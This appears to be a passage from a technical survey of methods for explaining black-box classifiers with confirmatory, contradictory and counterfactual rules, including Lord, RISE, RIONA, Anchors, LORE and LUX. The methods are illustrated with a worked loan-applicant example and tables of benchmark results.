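1. Lord stores the training examples in a tree. Each example is a path that starts with its class and continues with its conditions, from the most common to the least common. Examples that begin in the same way share the start of their paths.
2. Each node of the tree records how many examples pass through it. It also gets two numbers, one from a walk that numbers every node before its descendants and one from a walk that numbers every node after them. A node lies above another exactly when its first number is smaller and its second is larger.
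3. The N-list of a condition contains all the nodes for that condition. To count the examples that meet two conditions, Lord compares the two lists, picks out the pairs in which one node lies above the other, and adds up the counts of the lower nodes.

Huynh and colleagues illustrate this with eight training examples. One class has a single node, numbered (7, 11), which three examples pass through. A condition has two nodes, (9, 7) with two examples and (12, 8) with one. Both lie below the class node, because 9 and 12 are greater than 7 while 7 and 8 are less than 11. So 2 + 1 = 3 examples meet the condition and belong to the class. No other examples meet the condition, so with *m* = 1 the rule scores (3 + 3/8)/(3 + 1) ≈ 0.84. Lord never has to reread the data, and it can delete the tree once it has the lists.

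Huynh and colleagues tested Lord on 24 public datasets, ranging in size from 148 examples to 5 million. They compared it with RIPPER, with CMAR, which selects from a large pool of frequent patterns, and with PyIDS, which searches for a small, readable set of rules. The averages below are for the 22 datasets that all these methods could process.

| Method | Accuracy | Rules | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
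| Lord | 92.7% | 9,391 | 94 s |
| Lord, faster variant | 92.7% | 6,361 | 32 s |
| RIPPER | 91.5% | 112 | 8,643 s |
| CMAR | 80.6% | 1,945 | 116 s |
| PyIDS | 72.9% | 50 | 2,569 s |

The faster variant searches for a new rule only when the rules found so far misclassify an example or fail to cover it. Lord used *m* = 0.1 throughout. Choosing the best *m* for each dataset raised Lord's accuracy to 93.1%, but this figure is inflated because the choice was based on that same accuracy.

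Lord's lead over RIPPER is less impressive than it looks in the table. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and nearly all of RIPPER's average running time comes from the forest data, where it took about 49 hours and Lord took 24 minutes. The times also exclude dividing numbers into ranges, which on the largest dataset added seven and a half hours to the almost 15 hours of Lord's search. RIPPER ran out of memory on that dataset.

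The dataset closest to the running example describes 1,000 German loan applicants, 70% of whom belong to the larger class. Lord classified 75.0% of them correctly and RIPPER 71.1%. Always choosing the larger class would give 70%, so even the best available rules only slightly improve a lender's predictions of who will repay. Lord's searches produced 472 different rules for this data, and the filter reduced them to 298, with between three and four conditions each. A person can easily read any one of these rules, but not all 298.

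Lord's default of *m* = 0.1 suits classification better than explanation. With that setting, a rule that covers only one repayer in the loan data would score 0.96, higher than the 0.90 for "I and C". A lender that wants rules for people to read should raise *m* before running Lord.

### From training examples to a new applicant

Lord finds rules for past cases, but people usually need explanations for new ones. To classify a new case, Lord looks up all the rules that cover it and uses the best one, whatever class it predicts. A lender that wants a confirmatory rule would instead take the best of the covering rules that predict the same class as the black box. The lookup is quick, but it may find no such rule, because Lord searched for rules to cover past applicants, not this one.

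The alternative is to run the search directly on the applicant, as in the loan example. Methods that wait for a case before learning are called lazy. LazyRule, which Korfhage (2012) developed in the thesis *Lazy Rule Learning*, grows a rule for each class from the conditions of the new case and keeps the best. In Korfhage's example about whether to play a game outdoors, a rainy day with no wind produces the rule "not windy, so play". Hüllermeier and colleagues also search for the best covering rule on each side when a case arrives. The method in *Lazy Learning of Bayesian Rules* also builds one rule per case, but the rule's head is a small probability model instead of a fixed class.

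Huynh and colleagues tried a lazy version of Lord that forms the best covering rule for each class and predicts the class whose rule scores highest. It was less accurate than the ordinary version. This counts against using newly formed rules to choose a class, but a confirmatory rule does not have to choose one because the black box already has. The result also shows that a search aimed at one case can find a high-scoring rule for the wrong class, so a good score for the confirmatory rule does not prove that the prediction is right.

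### RISE and RIONA

Lord returns to AQ's method of starting from single examples, though AQ searched for rules from only some of them. Domingos's algorithm RISE instead treats each training example as a rule with one condition for every feature, and makes these rules more general step by step. For each rule, it finds the nearest example of the same class that the rule does not yet cover. It then drops the categorical conditions that this example fails and stretches the numeric intervals just far enough to include it. RISE keeps the change if the whole set of rules classifies the training data at least as well as before.

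On 30 datasets, RISE averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for CN2 and 78.3% for PEBLS, which classifies each case by its nearest stored examples. RISE beat both on 14 of the datasets.

RISE is less useful for confirmatory rules than these figures suggest, because it classifies a case by the nearest rule even when that rule does not cover the case. The share of test cases that no rule covered ranged from 7% on a mushroom dataset to 96% on a sonar dataset. For those cases, the nearest rule has at least one condition that the case does not meet, so a loan officer who read the rule as a description of the applicant would be misled.

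*Explainability in RIONA Algorithm Combining Rule Induction and Instance-Based Learning* (Góra, Skowron and Wojna, 2023) describes RIONA, which combines rules and nearest neighbours so that the rules always cover the new case. RIONA pairs the new case with one past case at a time and builds a rule from what they share. In the basic version, a categorical feature becomes a condition only if both cases have the same value. A numeric feature becomes the interval between the two values, so an applicant aged 30 and a past borrower aged 41 give "age from 30 to 41". The rule's conclusion is the past borrower's outcome.

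RIONA then checks whether anyone with a different outcome fits this rule. If nobody does, the rule is consistent and the past borrower counts as a vote for their own outcome. The outcome with the most votes becomes the prediction.

Góra and colleagues prove that this simple vote gives the same answer as a procedure that requires far more computation. A consistent rule is *maximally general* if loosening any of its conditions would let in an example of another class. They show that the rule RIONA builds from a new case and a past case is consistent exactly when some maximally general consistent rule covers both cases.

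- If the shared rule is consistent, loosen its conditions one at a time, each as far as consistency allows. The result is maximally general and still covers both cases.
- If the shared rule is inconsistent, it covers some example of another class. Any rule that covers both cases is at least as general, so it covers that example too and is also inconsistent.

RIONA's vote count is therefore the number of past cases covered by any of the maximally general consistent rules that apply to the new case. RIONA gets this count without writing out the rules, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of training examples.

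RIONA also restricts the vote to the *k* past cases nearest to the new one, and the equivalence still holds if the rules come only from those cases. With one neighbour, RIONA becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and with all past cases as neighbours it becomes a full rule-based one. If a user asks for reasons, a program can list the rules from the neighbourhood. The computation needed grows with 2*ᵏ* (1,024 for ten neighbours) instead of 2*ⁿ*, where *n* is the number of past cases in the whole dataset.

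The equivalence applies to predictions and does not guarantee that the listed rules hold across all the data. A rule with no exceptions among ten neighbours may have many among the other 190 past applicants, so the lender should recompute the rule's confidence on all 200 before showing the rule to anyone.

Requiring consistency causes a bigger problem in the loan example. The six past borrowers who match the applicant on all four conditions had different outcomes, so no rule that covers the applicant is consistent, and RIONA would record no votes for either class. With more features, the six would differ from each other and consistent rules could appear, though many would cover very few people. The m-estimate handles such data better because it allows for exceptions and takes into account how many there are relative to the size of the group.

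### What a greedy search can miss

A greedy search evaluates conditions one at a time, so it can miss two conditions that matter only together. For example, a different lender might have 200 past borrowers, 100 of them business owners and 100 employees. In each group, 50 people took a large loan and 50 took a small one. All the business owners with large loans repaid, and so did all the employees with small loans. Only 10 of the 50 business owners with small loans repaid, and only 10 of the 50 employees with large loans did.

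Suppose the base rate is again 60% and a new applicant is a business owner who wants a large loan. Of the 100 business owners, 60 repaid, and so did 60 of the 100 people with large loans. Each condition therefore scores 0.60, which is no better than the empty body. The search stops immediately, even though the two conditions together would have scored (50 + 6)/(50 + 10) = 0.93.

Lord's filter gives a rough idea of how often greedy searches on real data miss the best rule for their starting example. On average, it eliminated 38% of the rules because searches that started from other examples had found better ones. The second-highest share was on a dataset of noughts-and-crosses positions, where it eliminated 170 of 201 rules. The search may have done so badly there because a win depends on three squares in a row, and a single square reveals little.

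Repeating the two loops does not help much, and if the search has stopped at an empty body, there is nothing left to delete. Huynh and colleagues tested a version of Lord that alternates between adding and deleting until neither improves the rule. The results were identical on 13 of the 24 datasets. On the others, accuracy was sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower.

Running the search in reverse, starting with all the applicant's conditions and deleting them one by one, solves the problem of the two lenders. For the business owner, the score starts at 0.93 and stays there. In the original loan data, the search goes from all four conditions (0.63) to "I, C and R" (0.77) and then to "I and C" (0.85), the same rule as before. The reverse search fails when there are many features, because the full list of conditions covers no past applicant and the scores don't show which condition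 to delete. RISE avoids this by moving towards the nearest example.

A *beam search* keeps several bodies at each step instead of one. It can still go wrong if all the bodies it keeps are narrow. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) points out that greedy searches tend to choose conditions that exclude a large share of the examples early, which leaves little data for later steps. It therefore groups the candidates by the share of examples they retain and keeps the best of each group. With two groups in the loan data, the search would keep condition I, the best one that retains less than half of the applicants, and condition C, the only one that retains more than half.

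The most reliable remedy is to score every possible body. Methods that learn one rule at a time generally cannot do this, and *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022) names OPUS (1995) as the most notable exception. Harmony (2006), which also looks for the best rule for each training example, makes an exhaustive search possible by ignoring rules below a minimum coverage. Huynh and colleagues object that a low minimum makes the search far too large, while a high one may exclude the best rule.

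Their objection matters less when only one applicant needs an explanation and the rule must be short enough to read. The table shows how many rule bodies a search must score in the worst case.

| Conditions true of the instance | Greedy search (adding only) | All bodies with up to four conditions | All bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 210 | 6,195 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 820 | 102,090 | about 1.1 trillion |
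| 100 | 5,050 | about 4.1 million | about 10³⁰ |

A computer can quickly score a hundred thousand bodies on a dataset of ordinary size, so a lender with 40 features and a limit of four conditions has little reason to search greedily. Greedy search is still needed for long rules, thousands of features, or separate searches on millions of cases. In the loan data, the greedy search scored nine of the 15 bodies. The best of the other six is "C and J", with 0.65, so "I and C" is the best of all 15.

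However, the more rule bodies an exhaustive search compares, the more likely it is that the best one's score is partly due to luck. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* shows that the m-estimate only partly solves this problem, since it corrects for the size of a group but not for the number of rules compared. *Extreme Value Correction* adjusts the score using the statistics of extreme values, which describe how high the best of many random results tends to be. A lender with enough data can instead set aside some past loans before the search and use them to recalculate the winning rule's confidence.

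## Finding a covering rule by querying the model

Someone who wants an explanation may have no past cases to search. An outside auditor, for example, may be able to send applications to a lender's model without seeing the lender's records. The auditor can create cases similar to the instance, query the model for their labels, and extract a rule from the results. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* assumes this kind of access, with as many queries as necessary, and gives a legal dispute and a company stress-testing its own software as examples.

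Queries also help when the records contain few cases like the one being explained. Motallebi, Anik and Zaïane point out in *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using BARBE* that methods which learn from the nearest training cases can perform badly when those cases are sparse. Only six past borrowers share all four of our applicant's conditions, but a program can generate a thousand more and collect the model's prediction for each.

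However, the resulting rule describes only the model, because querying the model can't show whether such people repay their loans. Queries also take computing time, and the way the program generates invented applicants affects every figure it reports.

### Anchors: fix some features and vary the rest

The best-known method of this kind comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. An anchor is a confirmatory rule that almost settles the prediction. If an applicant keeps the values named in the rule and everything else varies, the model still nearly always gives the same answer. For a body *A* and an instance *x*,

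precision(*A*) = the probability that *b(z)* = *b(x)*,

where *z* is a random case with the features in *A* held at the instance's values. This "precision" is the rule's fidelity, measured on generated cases. *A* is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, often 0.95. The program can only estimate precision from samples, so it requires the rule to reach τ with high probability.

*MAnchors* (2025), which speeds the method up by reusing earlier rules, summarises the search roughly as follows.

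1. Start with an empty body and list the conditions that are true of the instance.
2. Form one candidate for each unused condition by adding it to the body.
3. For each candidate, generate cases that keep the candidate's features fixed, and ask the model to label them.
4. If any candidates reach τ, return the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise keep the most precise candidate and go back to step 2.

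Suppose the lender's model predicts "repay" for 84% of generated applicants with a clean record (C), and for a smaller share when any other single condition is fixed. The search adds C to the rule. If fixing I as well raises the share to 97%, the search stops at "I and C, so repay". This is the same rule as before, but the 97% is based on predictions for generated applicants, while the earlier 90% was based on real borrowers.

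This search doesn't need the m-estimate, because the program can always generate more cases for a candidate that looks good on only a few. But it must avoid wasting queries on poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, each query is a play, and a play wins when the model repeats its original prediction.

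The algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision. It repeatedly queries the model about the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound, until the leader's lower bound is no longer clearly below the rival's upper bound. A poor candidate such as "R, so repay" therefore uses few queries.

The bounds come from the Kullback–Leibler divergence *d*(*p*, *q*), which Sasaki's method also uses to compare probabilities. After *n* queries with an observed precision of *p*, the algorithm rules out a true precision of *q* once *n* × *d*(*p*, *q*) exceeds a set limit. Rules close to the threshold therefore take by far the most queries to judge. With a limit of ln 20 ≈ 3, which suits a 5% chance of error in one comparison, it takes about 250 queries to show that a candidate with an observed precision of 98% has a true precision above 95%. A candidate at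 96% needs about 2,700.

The software differs somewhat from this outline. *GANchors* (2019) notes that Ribeiro and colleagues added a beam search because a purely greedy search explores too little. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that, for text, the default version looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, since short rules tend to cover more.

A strict threshold can leave the user with a very long rule or none. The Alan Turing Institute lists this among the method's limitations, along with the heavy sampling and the need to divide numeric features into ranges. But in a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people given anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people given linear explanations or no explanation. This matches the goal Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had set in *Nothing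 Else Matters* (2016), where they asked whether an explanation lets people predict what a model will do.

### LORE: build a neighbourhood, then fit a tree

LORE generates neighbouring cases before it searches for a rule, and it ensures that about half of them receive each prediction. This balance matters because a rule has to separate the classes. If the model predicted "repay" for 97% of the neighbours, a tree that always predicted "repay" would match the model on 97% of them without explaining any of its decisions.

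A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, produces each half. For 1,000 neighbours, it works like this:

1. Start with 500 copies of the instance.
2. Score every copy and select the fittest.
3. Swap some feature values between pairs of them, and replace other values with random ones drawn from the feature's usual distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten generations.

For the half that should share the instance's prediction, the fitness of a case *z* is

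[1 if *b(z)* = *b(x)*] + (1 − distance from *x* to *z*) − [1 if *z* is identical to *x*].

With four yes-or-no features, the distance is the share of features that differ. An exact copy of our applicant scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An applicant who differs only in owning a home, and for whom the model also predicts repayment, scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. If the model predicted default instead, the score would be 0.75. The second run reverses the first term, so it gives the highest scores to close neighbours with the opposite prediction.

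LORE then fits a decision tree to all 1,000 labelled cases. The tree tests a series of features, and the instance's values lead to one leaf, which gives the predicted class. The conditions along that path form the body of the rule. The counterfactual rules come from other leaves.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* tests this on data about incomes, criminal defendants and the 1,000 German loan applicants, with support vector machines, random forests and neural networks as black boxes. The table compares LORE's neighbourhood with simpler ones. Agreement on the instance is the share of cases in which the tree and the black box gave the instance the same class. The other two columns are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

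| Neighbourhood | Agreement on the instance | Fidelity of the tree | Fidelity of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE's genetic algorithm | 96.2% | 0.993 | 0.959 |
| 100 nearest test cases | 92.4% | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| Nearest cases plus random ones | 94.6% | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| The same, oversampled to balance the classes | 96.8% | 0.965 | 0.953 |

Simple oversampling comes very close to the genetic algorithm in the last column and slightly beats it in the first, so class balance may explain much of LORE's advantage for this kind of rule. The fidelity score also overstates how well the tree matches the black box, because it is measured on the same artificial cases that LORE used to fit the tree.

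LORE's rules were about as precise as those from Anchors and consistently covered more cases, although LORE sets no precision threshold. The two methods can give quite different reasons for the same decision. For one German applicant, the conditions in Anchors' rule were a critical credit history and a loan of at most 18 months, while those in LORE's rule were a critical credit history, a loan above 836, home ownership and no other debtors.

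The tree and the black box sometimes disagree about the instance, as the first column of the table shows. LORE's rule then covers the instance but predicts a different class from the black box. This happened for 7.5% of instances in the German data. Such a rule fits the definition of a contradictory rule, but LORE presents it as the reason for the decision. A later version requires the tree to agree with the black box on the instance. It also generates several neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one, so that the rule depends less on chance.

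### Applicants who could not exist

A program that changes features separately can generate a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. The model will still label this applicant, and the tree may add a branch to fit that label. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, call a branch that rests only on generated cases a "phantom branch". In their experiments, LORE's trees had a larger share of phantom branches when there were more features. They argue that these branches make explanations needlessly complicated, and that experts can learn little from cases that may not occur in reality. *GANchors* similarly argues that the altered images Anchors creates do not resemble those the model learned from.

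Bobek and Nalepa's method, LUX, builds the neighbourhood mainly from real cases. It takes the nearest cases from each predicted class, then adds cases from the instance's class that lie close to the neighbours from other classes. This fills in both sides of the boundary. It also divides the training data into dense clusters and includes every cluster that overlaps the neighbourhood.

LUX still creates some artificial cases, but only near real ones about which the model is unusually uncertain. It uses SHAP values to decide which way to shift them. When building the tree, LUX also multiplies the usual score for each split by the feature's SHAP importance. A split may combine two features in a sloping line, which often shortens the tree but produces conditions such as "x2 < 1.00 × x1 + 12.36" that are hard to read without a plot.

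Bobek and Nalepa ranked four explainers on 57 real datasets, with 4 as the best rank. For fidelity, LUX averaged 3.40, LORE 2.54 and Anchors 1.58. For simplicity, LUX averaged 3.53, Anchors 2.84 and LORE 1.57. Coverage was nearly equal for these three and much worse for the fourth explainer, EXPLAN. But LUX is slow on large datasets because it needs SHAP values, a neighbourhood and a clustering for every explanation.

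LUX also loses much of the benefit of querying, since an auditor without the lender's data cannot use it and it has few real cases to draw on in sparse regions. Phantom branches are a fault for a loan officer, who has no use for a rule about impossible people, but a developer may want to know how the model would treat an applicant unlike any in the records. Bobek and Nalepa accept that artificial cases can help with debugging.

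### Stricter guarantees

Anchors allows exceptions to its rules, and its guarantee applies only to the cases it generates. MinSetCover, an earlier method for credit decisions, finds a short rule that has no exceptions in a database. When the database is small, the lack of exceptions is weak evidence that the model follows the rule. For example, if only three customers in the database have ten open accounts and the model refused all three, the rule "if a customer has ten open accounts, refuse" has no exceptions.

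*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* therefore also looks for exceptions outside the database. A program called GeCo takes the candidate rule and searches for any possible customer who satisfies it but gets the opposite decision. If GeCo finds one, the rule needs another condition to exclude that customer.

The paper gives the example of a refused customer aged 50 with four accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The candidate rule is "age at most 50 and at least four accounts, so refuse". GeCo finds two exceptions, one with five accounts and an income of 900, the other with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Adding the condition "income at most 500" excludes both. If GeCo finds no more exceptions, the search ends.

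By this test, 97.4% of MinSetCover's rules on a dataset about incomes had exceptions, as did 87.0% of those from Anchors. Anchors doesn't guarantee rules without exceptions, so the second figure is a weaker criticism. The test also counts every combination of feature values, so a sensible rule can fail because of one unrealistic customer. The new method's rules are only as reliable as GeCo's search. On a large dataset of Yelp reviews, with a neural network as the black box, the method's two main versions returned rules with exceptions for 16% and 23% of instances.

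Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, allow exceptions but limit the length of the rule. They give a solver a sample of cases labelled by the model, and the solver searches for the rule of at most *k* conditions that makes the fewest errors. An error is a covered case that the model puts in a different class from the case being explained, or an uncovered case that it puts in the same class.

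The second kind of error favours broad rules. We can see this in the loan table if we treat the recorded outcomes as predictions. "I and C, so repay" makes 80 errors, because 5 of the people it covers defaulted and 75 people it misses repaid. "C, so repay" makes 60 errors, 35 of the first kind and 25 of the second. The solver would therefore choose "C, so repay", even though 27% of the people it covers defaulted, compared with 10% for "I and C".

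Koriche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's expected share of exceptions is at most ε above the lowest error rate that any rule of that length can achieve. With *d* yes-or-no features, this takes

*m* ≥ (2/ε²)(*k* ln *d* + ln(2/δ))

labelled cases. For 60 features, five conditions and 95% certainty, a margin of ten percentage points takes about 4,800 cases. The 1,000 cases used in their experiments guarantee only a margin of 22 points. Koriche and colleagues also stress that the bound holds on average over instances, so the rule for one particular applicant may be much worse.

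In practice the rules did better than the bound suggests. On 25 datasets with neural networks as black boxes, the share of exceptions was below 20% for 20 datasets, and lower than that of Anchors on every one. The comparison is hard to interpret, however, because Anchors had an error of 97% on a credit dataset, which is strange for a method that demands high precision. Koriche and colleagues explain that its rules sometimes gave a class the model had not predicted. Anchors needed less than a second per rule, while the solver reached its one-minute limit on most datasets. When the solver runs out of time, it returns the best rule found so far, and the guarantee does not apply to that rule.

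*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) presents fast ways to find rules that have no exceptions in a given sample and no unnecessary conditions. For each sampled case whose prediction differs from the instance's, the program lists the features on which the two differ. A rule has no exceptions in the sample if it includes at least one feature from every list. The program starts with a rule that includes all the features and tries dropping each one in turn, keeping it only if some list would otherwise have no feature left in the rule.

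Their small example has four yes-or-no features and a sample of seven cases. Two minimal rules fit the sample, one using only feature 1 and the other using features 2 and 4. When they add the other nine possible cases, the rule using features 2 and 4 still has no exceptions, but the rule using feature 1 does. The original sample could not have shown which rule would hold for all the cases, because the guarantee is exact for the sample but does not extend to cases outside it.

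The method is fast enough for large samples. On 30 datasets, some with over a million rows, finding one rule took at most 71 seconds after the program had reduced the lists to the minimal ones. That reduction took almost nine hours in the worst case, but the program can skip it when finding only one rule. Finding the shortest rule is harder, and no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

### Comparison with rules grown from training data

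| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it guarantees | Opposite-class rule that covers the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search on past cases | Past cases with labels | Counting | Exact counts for those cases | Yes, with the other class as head |
| Anchors | Queries and a way to resample features | Up to thousands of queries per candidate | Precision of at least τ on generated cases, with high probability | Not in its standard form |
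| LORE | Queries and feature distributions | About 10,000 queries | Nothing | Only by mistake |
| LUX | Training data and the model's confidence | SHAP values and clustering | Nothing | Only by mistake |
| Counterfactual check | Queries and the possible feature values | Repeated searches for exceptions | No exception that the search can find | Impossible |
| Constraint programming | A labelled sample | Up to a minute of solving | Near-lowest error on average, if the solver finishes | Not under its guarantee |
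| Exact rules for a sample | A labelled sample | Seconds to minutes | No exceptions in the sample | Impossible |

An auditor who can only query the model has to use a method that generates cases. A lender with good records has less reason to do so, because counting recorded cases takes little computation and can use true outcomes, which queries don't provide.

The entries in the last column have simple explanations. LORE and LUX use a decision tree, which sends each instance to exactly one leaf, so only one complete path covers it. That path ends in the opposite class only when the tree disagrees with the black box. Methods that forbid exceptions cannot return a contradictory rule, because the instance itself would be an exception. Anchors allows exceptions, so a programmer could make it search for the opposite class, but few such rules would reach a fidelity of 0.95. For example, the rule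 "J and R, so default" had a fidelity of only 45% when the lender's model labelled the 20 new-in-job renters.

Methods that query the model can still find contradictory rules. LoRMIkA finds them in a generated neighbourhood, and the BARBE method of Motallebi and colleagues does so at least sometimes. BARBE labels artificial neighbours with the black box, learns statistically significant rules from them, and shows every rule that covers the instance. The model classified the sentence "A movie where tensions build and conflicts arise" as negative, but one of the five rules was "build, so positive", with a confidence of 31%. That rule is evidence for "positive" only if fewer than 31% of all the generated sentences were positive, so a user would also need to see the base rate in the neighbourhood.

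## Finding the contradictory rule

The greedy search that produced "I and C, so repay" can also find the contradictory rule if the lender changes the head. The model predicts "repay" for our applicant, so the new head is "default". The available conditions are still I, C, R and J, because the finished rule must cover the applicant.

The base rate of default is 40%, so with *m* = 10 we add ten imaginary applicants, four of whom defaulted, to the counts for every "default" rule. The rule with an empty body scores (80 + 4)/(200 + 10) = 0.40.

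| Step | Body | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | (30 + 4)/(52 + 10) | **0.55** |
| 1 | R | (45 + 4)/(85 + 10) | 0.52 |
| 1 | C | (35 + 4)/(130 + 10) | 0.28 |
| 1 | I | (20 + 4)/(90 + 10) | 0.24 |
| 2 | J, R | (14 + 4)/(20 + 10) | **0.60** |
| 2 | J, C | (9 + 4)/(27 + 10) | 0.35 |
| 2 | J, I | (4 + 4)/(14 + 10) | 0.33 |
| 3 | J, R, C | (5 + 4)/(10 + 10) | 0.45 |
| 3 | J, R, I | (3 + 4)/(8 + 10) | 0.39 |

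The search adds J, then R, and stops because any third condition lowers the score. Deleting J or R would lower it too. The contradictory rule is therefore "J and R, so default". The search skipped six of the 15 possible bodies, but none of them can score above 0.48, so "J and R" is the best of all 15.

With two classes, a body's score for "default" is one minus its score for "repay", so the lender doesn't need to count anything again. High income, for example, scores 0.76 for "repay" and 0.24 for "default". The best contradictory body is therefore the one with the lowest score for "repay". No body can be evidence for both classes, since a score above 0.60 for "repay" means a score below 0.40 for "default".

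The contradictory rule is more sensitive to *m* than the confirmatory rule, which stays the same until *m* reaches 550. The search returns "J and R" when *m* is below 40, J alone from 40 to about 117, and R alone above that. "J and R" covers only 20 people, so imaginary applicants soon outnumber the real ones as *m* rises. A lender who raises *m* to get broader rules should check how both rules change.

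The requirement that the body be true of the applicant matters more here than it did for the confirmatory rule. Without it, the search would start with "a previous default" (0.61) and then add "no high income" (0.85). All 30 past applicants who met both conditions defaulted, so this is a far stronger rule for "default" than "J and R". But our applicant has a high income and no previous default, so the rule is no evidence against this prediction.

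### How strong the rule has to be

A contradictory rule's confidence should at least exceed the base rate of the class it predicts. A fixed confidence threshold works less well, because even 50% is too strict when the opposite class is rare. If 4% of borrowers default, a group in which 20% default is worth knowing about. Rajapaksha and colleagues argue that the most predictive rules do not necessarily explain best.

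The lender must also decide how large a margin over the base rate is enough. Fisher's exact test can help by giving the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. If someone drew 20 of the 200 past applicants at random, the chance of getting 14 or more defaulters would be about 0.4%. That would be convincing for a rule chosen in advance, but the search chose "J and R" from 15 possible bodies. Multiplying by 15 to account for this gives a cautious upper limit of about 6.5%, just above the customary 5%. The lender can reasonably show this rule to a loan officer as a reason to look more closely, but should repeat the count on newer loans before treating the rule as an established pattern.

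Minimum coverage also affects the result. The search still ends at "J and R" with a minimum of ten people, but a minimum of 25 excludes that rule, so the search ends at J alone, where 30 of 52 people (58%) defaulted. A minimum that suits the confirmatory rule may be too high for the contradictory one, because the opposite class usually has fewer examples.

Very specific rules for the opposite class often arise by chance. Suppose a lender records 20 facts about each applicant and scores all 6,195 bodies with up to four conditions. Some of these bodies cover exactly six past borrowers. Even if their conditions are unrelated to repayment, about four in every thousand of them (0.4⁶) will cover six borrowers who all defaulted. Each such rule has a confidence of 100% and a score of (6 + 4)/(6 + 10) = 0.625, enough to displace "J and R".

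A rule with a long body also describes people who closely resemble the applicant. If the model is right about such people, most of them should have repaid. If nearly all of them defaulted, either the model fails for this kind of applicant or the rule is a fluke, and only new data can show which. In the loan table, six past borrowers match the applicant on all four conditions, and two of them (33%) defaulted. This is below the base rate, so the most specific evidence available does not count against the prediction.

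### When no rule qualifies

Some applicants have no contradictory rule. A second applicant, for example, has a high income and a clean record, does not rent, and has been in the same job for more than a year. Subtraction in the loan table gives the figures for all 15 bodies, and none has a default rate above the 40% base rate. The highest is 34%, for people who have been in their job for at least a year. Of the 26 past applicants who match on all four conditions, 25 repaid.

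The search finds no contradictory rule for the second applicant, which shows that nothing recorded about this applicant is associated with extra defaults. The first applicant, however, belongs to a group in which 70% defaulted. A loan officer who saw only the confirmatory rules would think the two cases much alike, because the second applicant's rule, "I, C and at least a year in the job, so repay", has a confidence of 95% (39 of 41) and the first applicant's has 90%.

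A search can also fail because there are too few data, the minimum coverage is too high, or the lender never recorded the relevant fact. A greedy search may miss a pair of conditions that matter only together. The lender should therefore report what the search covered instead of leaving the space blank. For the second applicant, the lender could write: "No combination of these four facts had a default rate above 40%. The highest was 34%, among 148 people."

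The meaning of a failed search also depends on the labels. If the labels are true outcomes, a failed search means that past borrowers provide no evidence against the prediction. If they are the model's own predictions, it means only that the model does not predict default unusually often for any group the applicant belongs to, and the model could still be overlooking a real risk.

### Choosing a rival when there are several classes

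With more than two classes, the lender must choose which one the contradictory rule should predict. Merging all the other classes into one is simple but can hide a high default rate. Suppose 60% of borrowers repay on time, 25% repay late and 15% default. In one group, 10% repay late and 30% default. The merged class "late or default" makes up 40% of this group, the same as overall, so the search misses the group even though its default rate is twice the overall rate.

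*From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between asking why a model did not predict any other class and asking why it did not predict one particular class. A user with a particular alternative in mind should get a rule for it. Otherwise the lender can use the class that the black box ranks second, or search for each rival class separately and show the rule that beats its class's base rate by the most. Separate searches are safer when one rival is much more costly than the others, though each extra search raises the risk of finding a rule that holds only by chance.

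Some existing methods handle several classes. *ReasonX* lets a user set up any number of contrasting instances, for one rival class or several. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) extracts combinations of feature values for every class from the model's predictions, then assigns the instance to the class with the highest confidence score. A program could use the combinations for the other classes as contradictory rules.

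### Contradictory and counterfactual rules

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* describes a counterfactual rule as an ordinary decision rule whose conclusion differs from the model's prediction. By that description, "J and R, so default" would be counterfactual. LoRMIkA's four rule types separate contradictory rules from counterfactual ones because they also depend on whether the rule's body is true of the instance. The loan data contain an example of each type.

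| | Head matches the prediction ("repay") | Head is the other class ("default") |
|---|---|---|
| **Body true of the applicant** | *Current supporting*, or confirmatory: I and C (45/50 = 90%) | *Current contradicting*, or contradictory: J and R (14/20 = 70%) |
| **Body false of the applicant** | *Hypothetical supporting*: I, C and at least a year in the job (39/41 = 95%) | *Hypothetical contradicting*, or counterfactual: a previous default and J (21/25 = 84%) |

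The two rules in the top row show a loan officer what already supports or contradicts the prediction. The bottom row shows what would be different if the applicant's circumstances changed. Its hypothetical supporting rule describes a change associated with an even safer loan, and its counterfactual rule describes one associated with default.

All four types can involve the same feature. *SQAPlanner* (Rajapaksha, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2021) applies them to models that predict which software files contain defects. Its example is a 200-line file that the model predicts to be defective.

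- Supporting: more than 150 lines, so defective.
- Contradicting: fewer than 500 lines, so clean.
- Hypothetical supporting: more than 300 lines, so defective.
- Counterfactual: fewer than 100 lines, so clean.

The file already has fewer than 500 lines, so the contradicting rule gives a developer nothing new to do. The counterfactual rule suggests splitting the file up. In a survey of 50 software practitioners, 80% said that counterfactual guidance would be useful, compared with 64% for contradicting guidance and 82% for supporting guidance. They judged descriptions of the guidance and had not used it.

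### Two ways to find counterfactual rules

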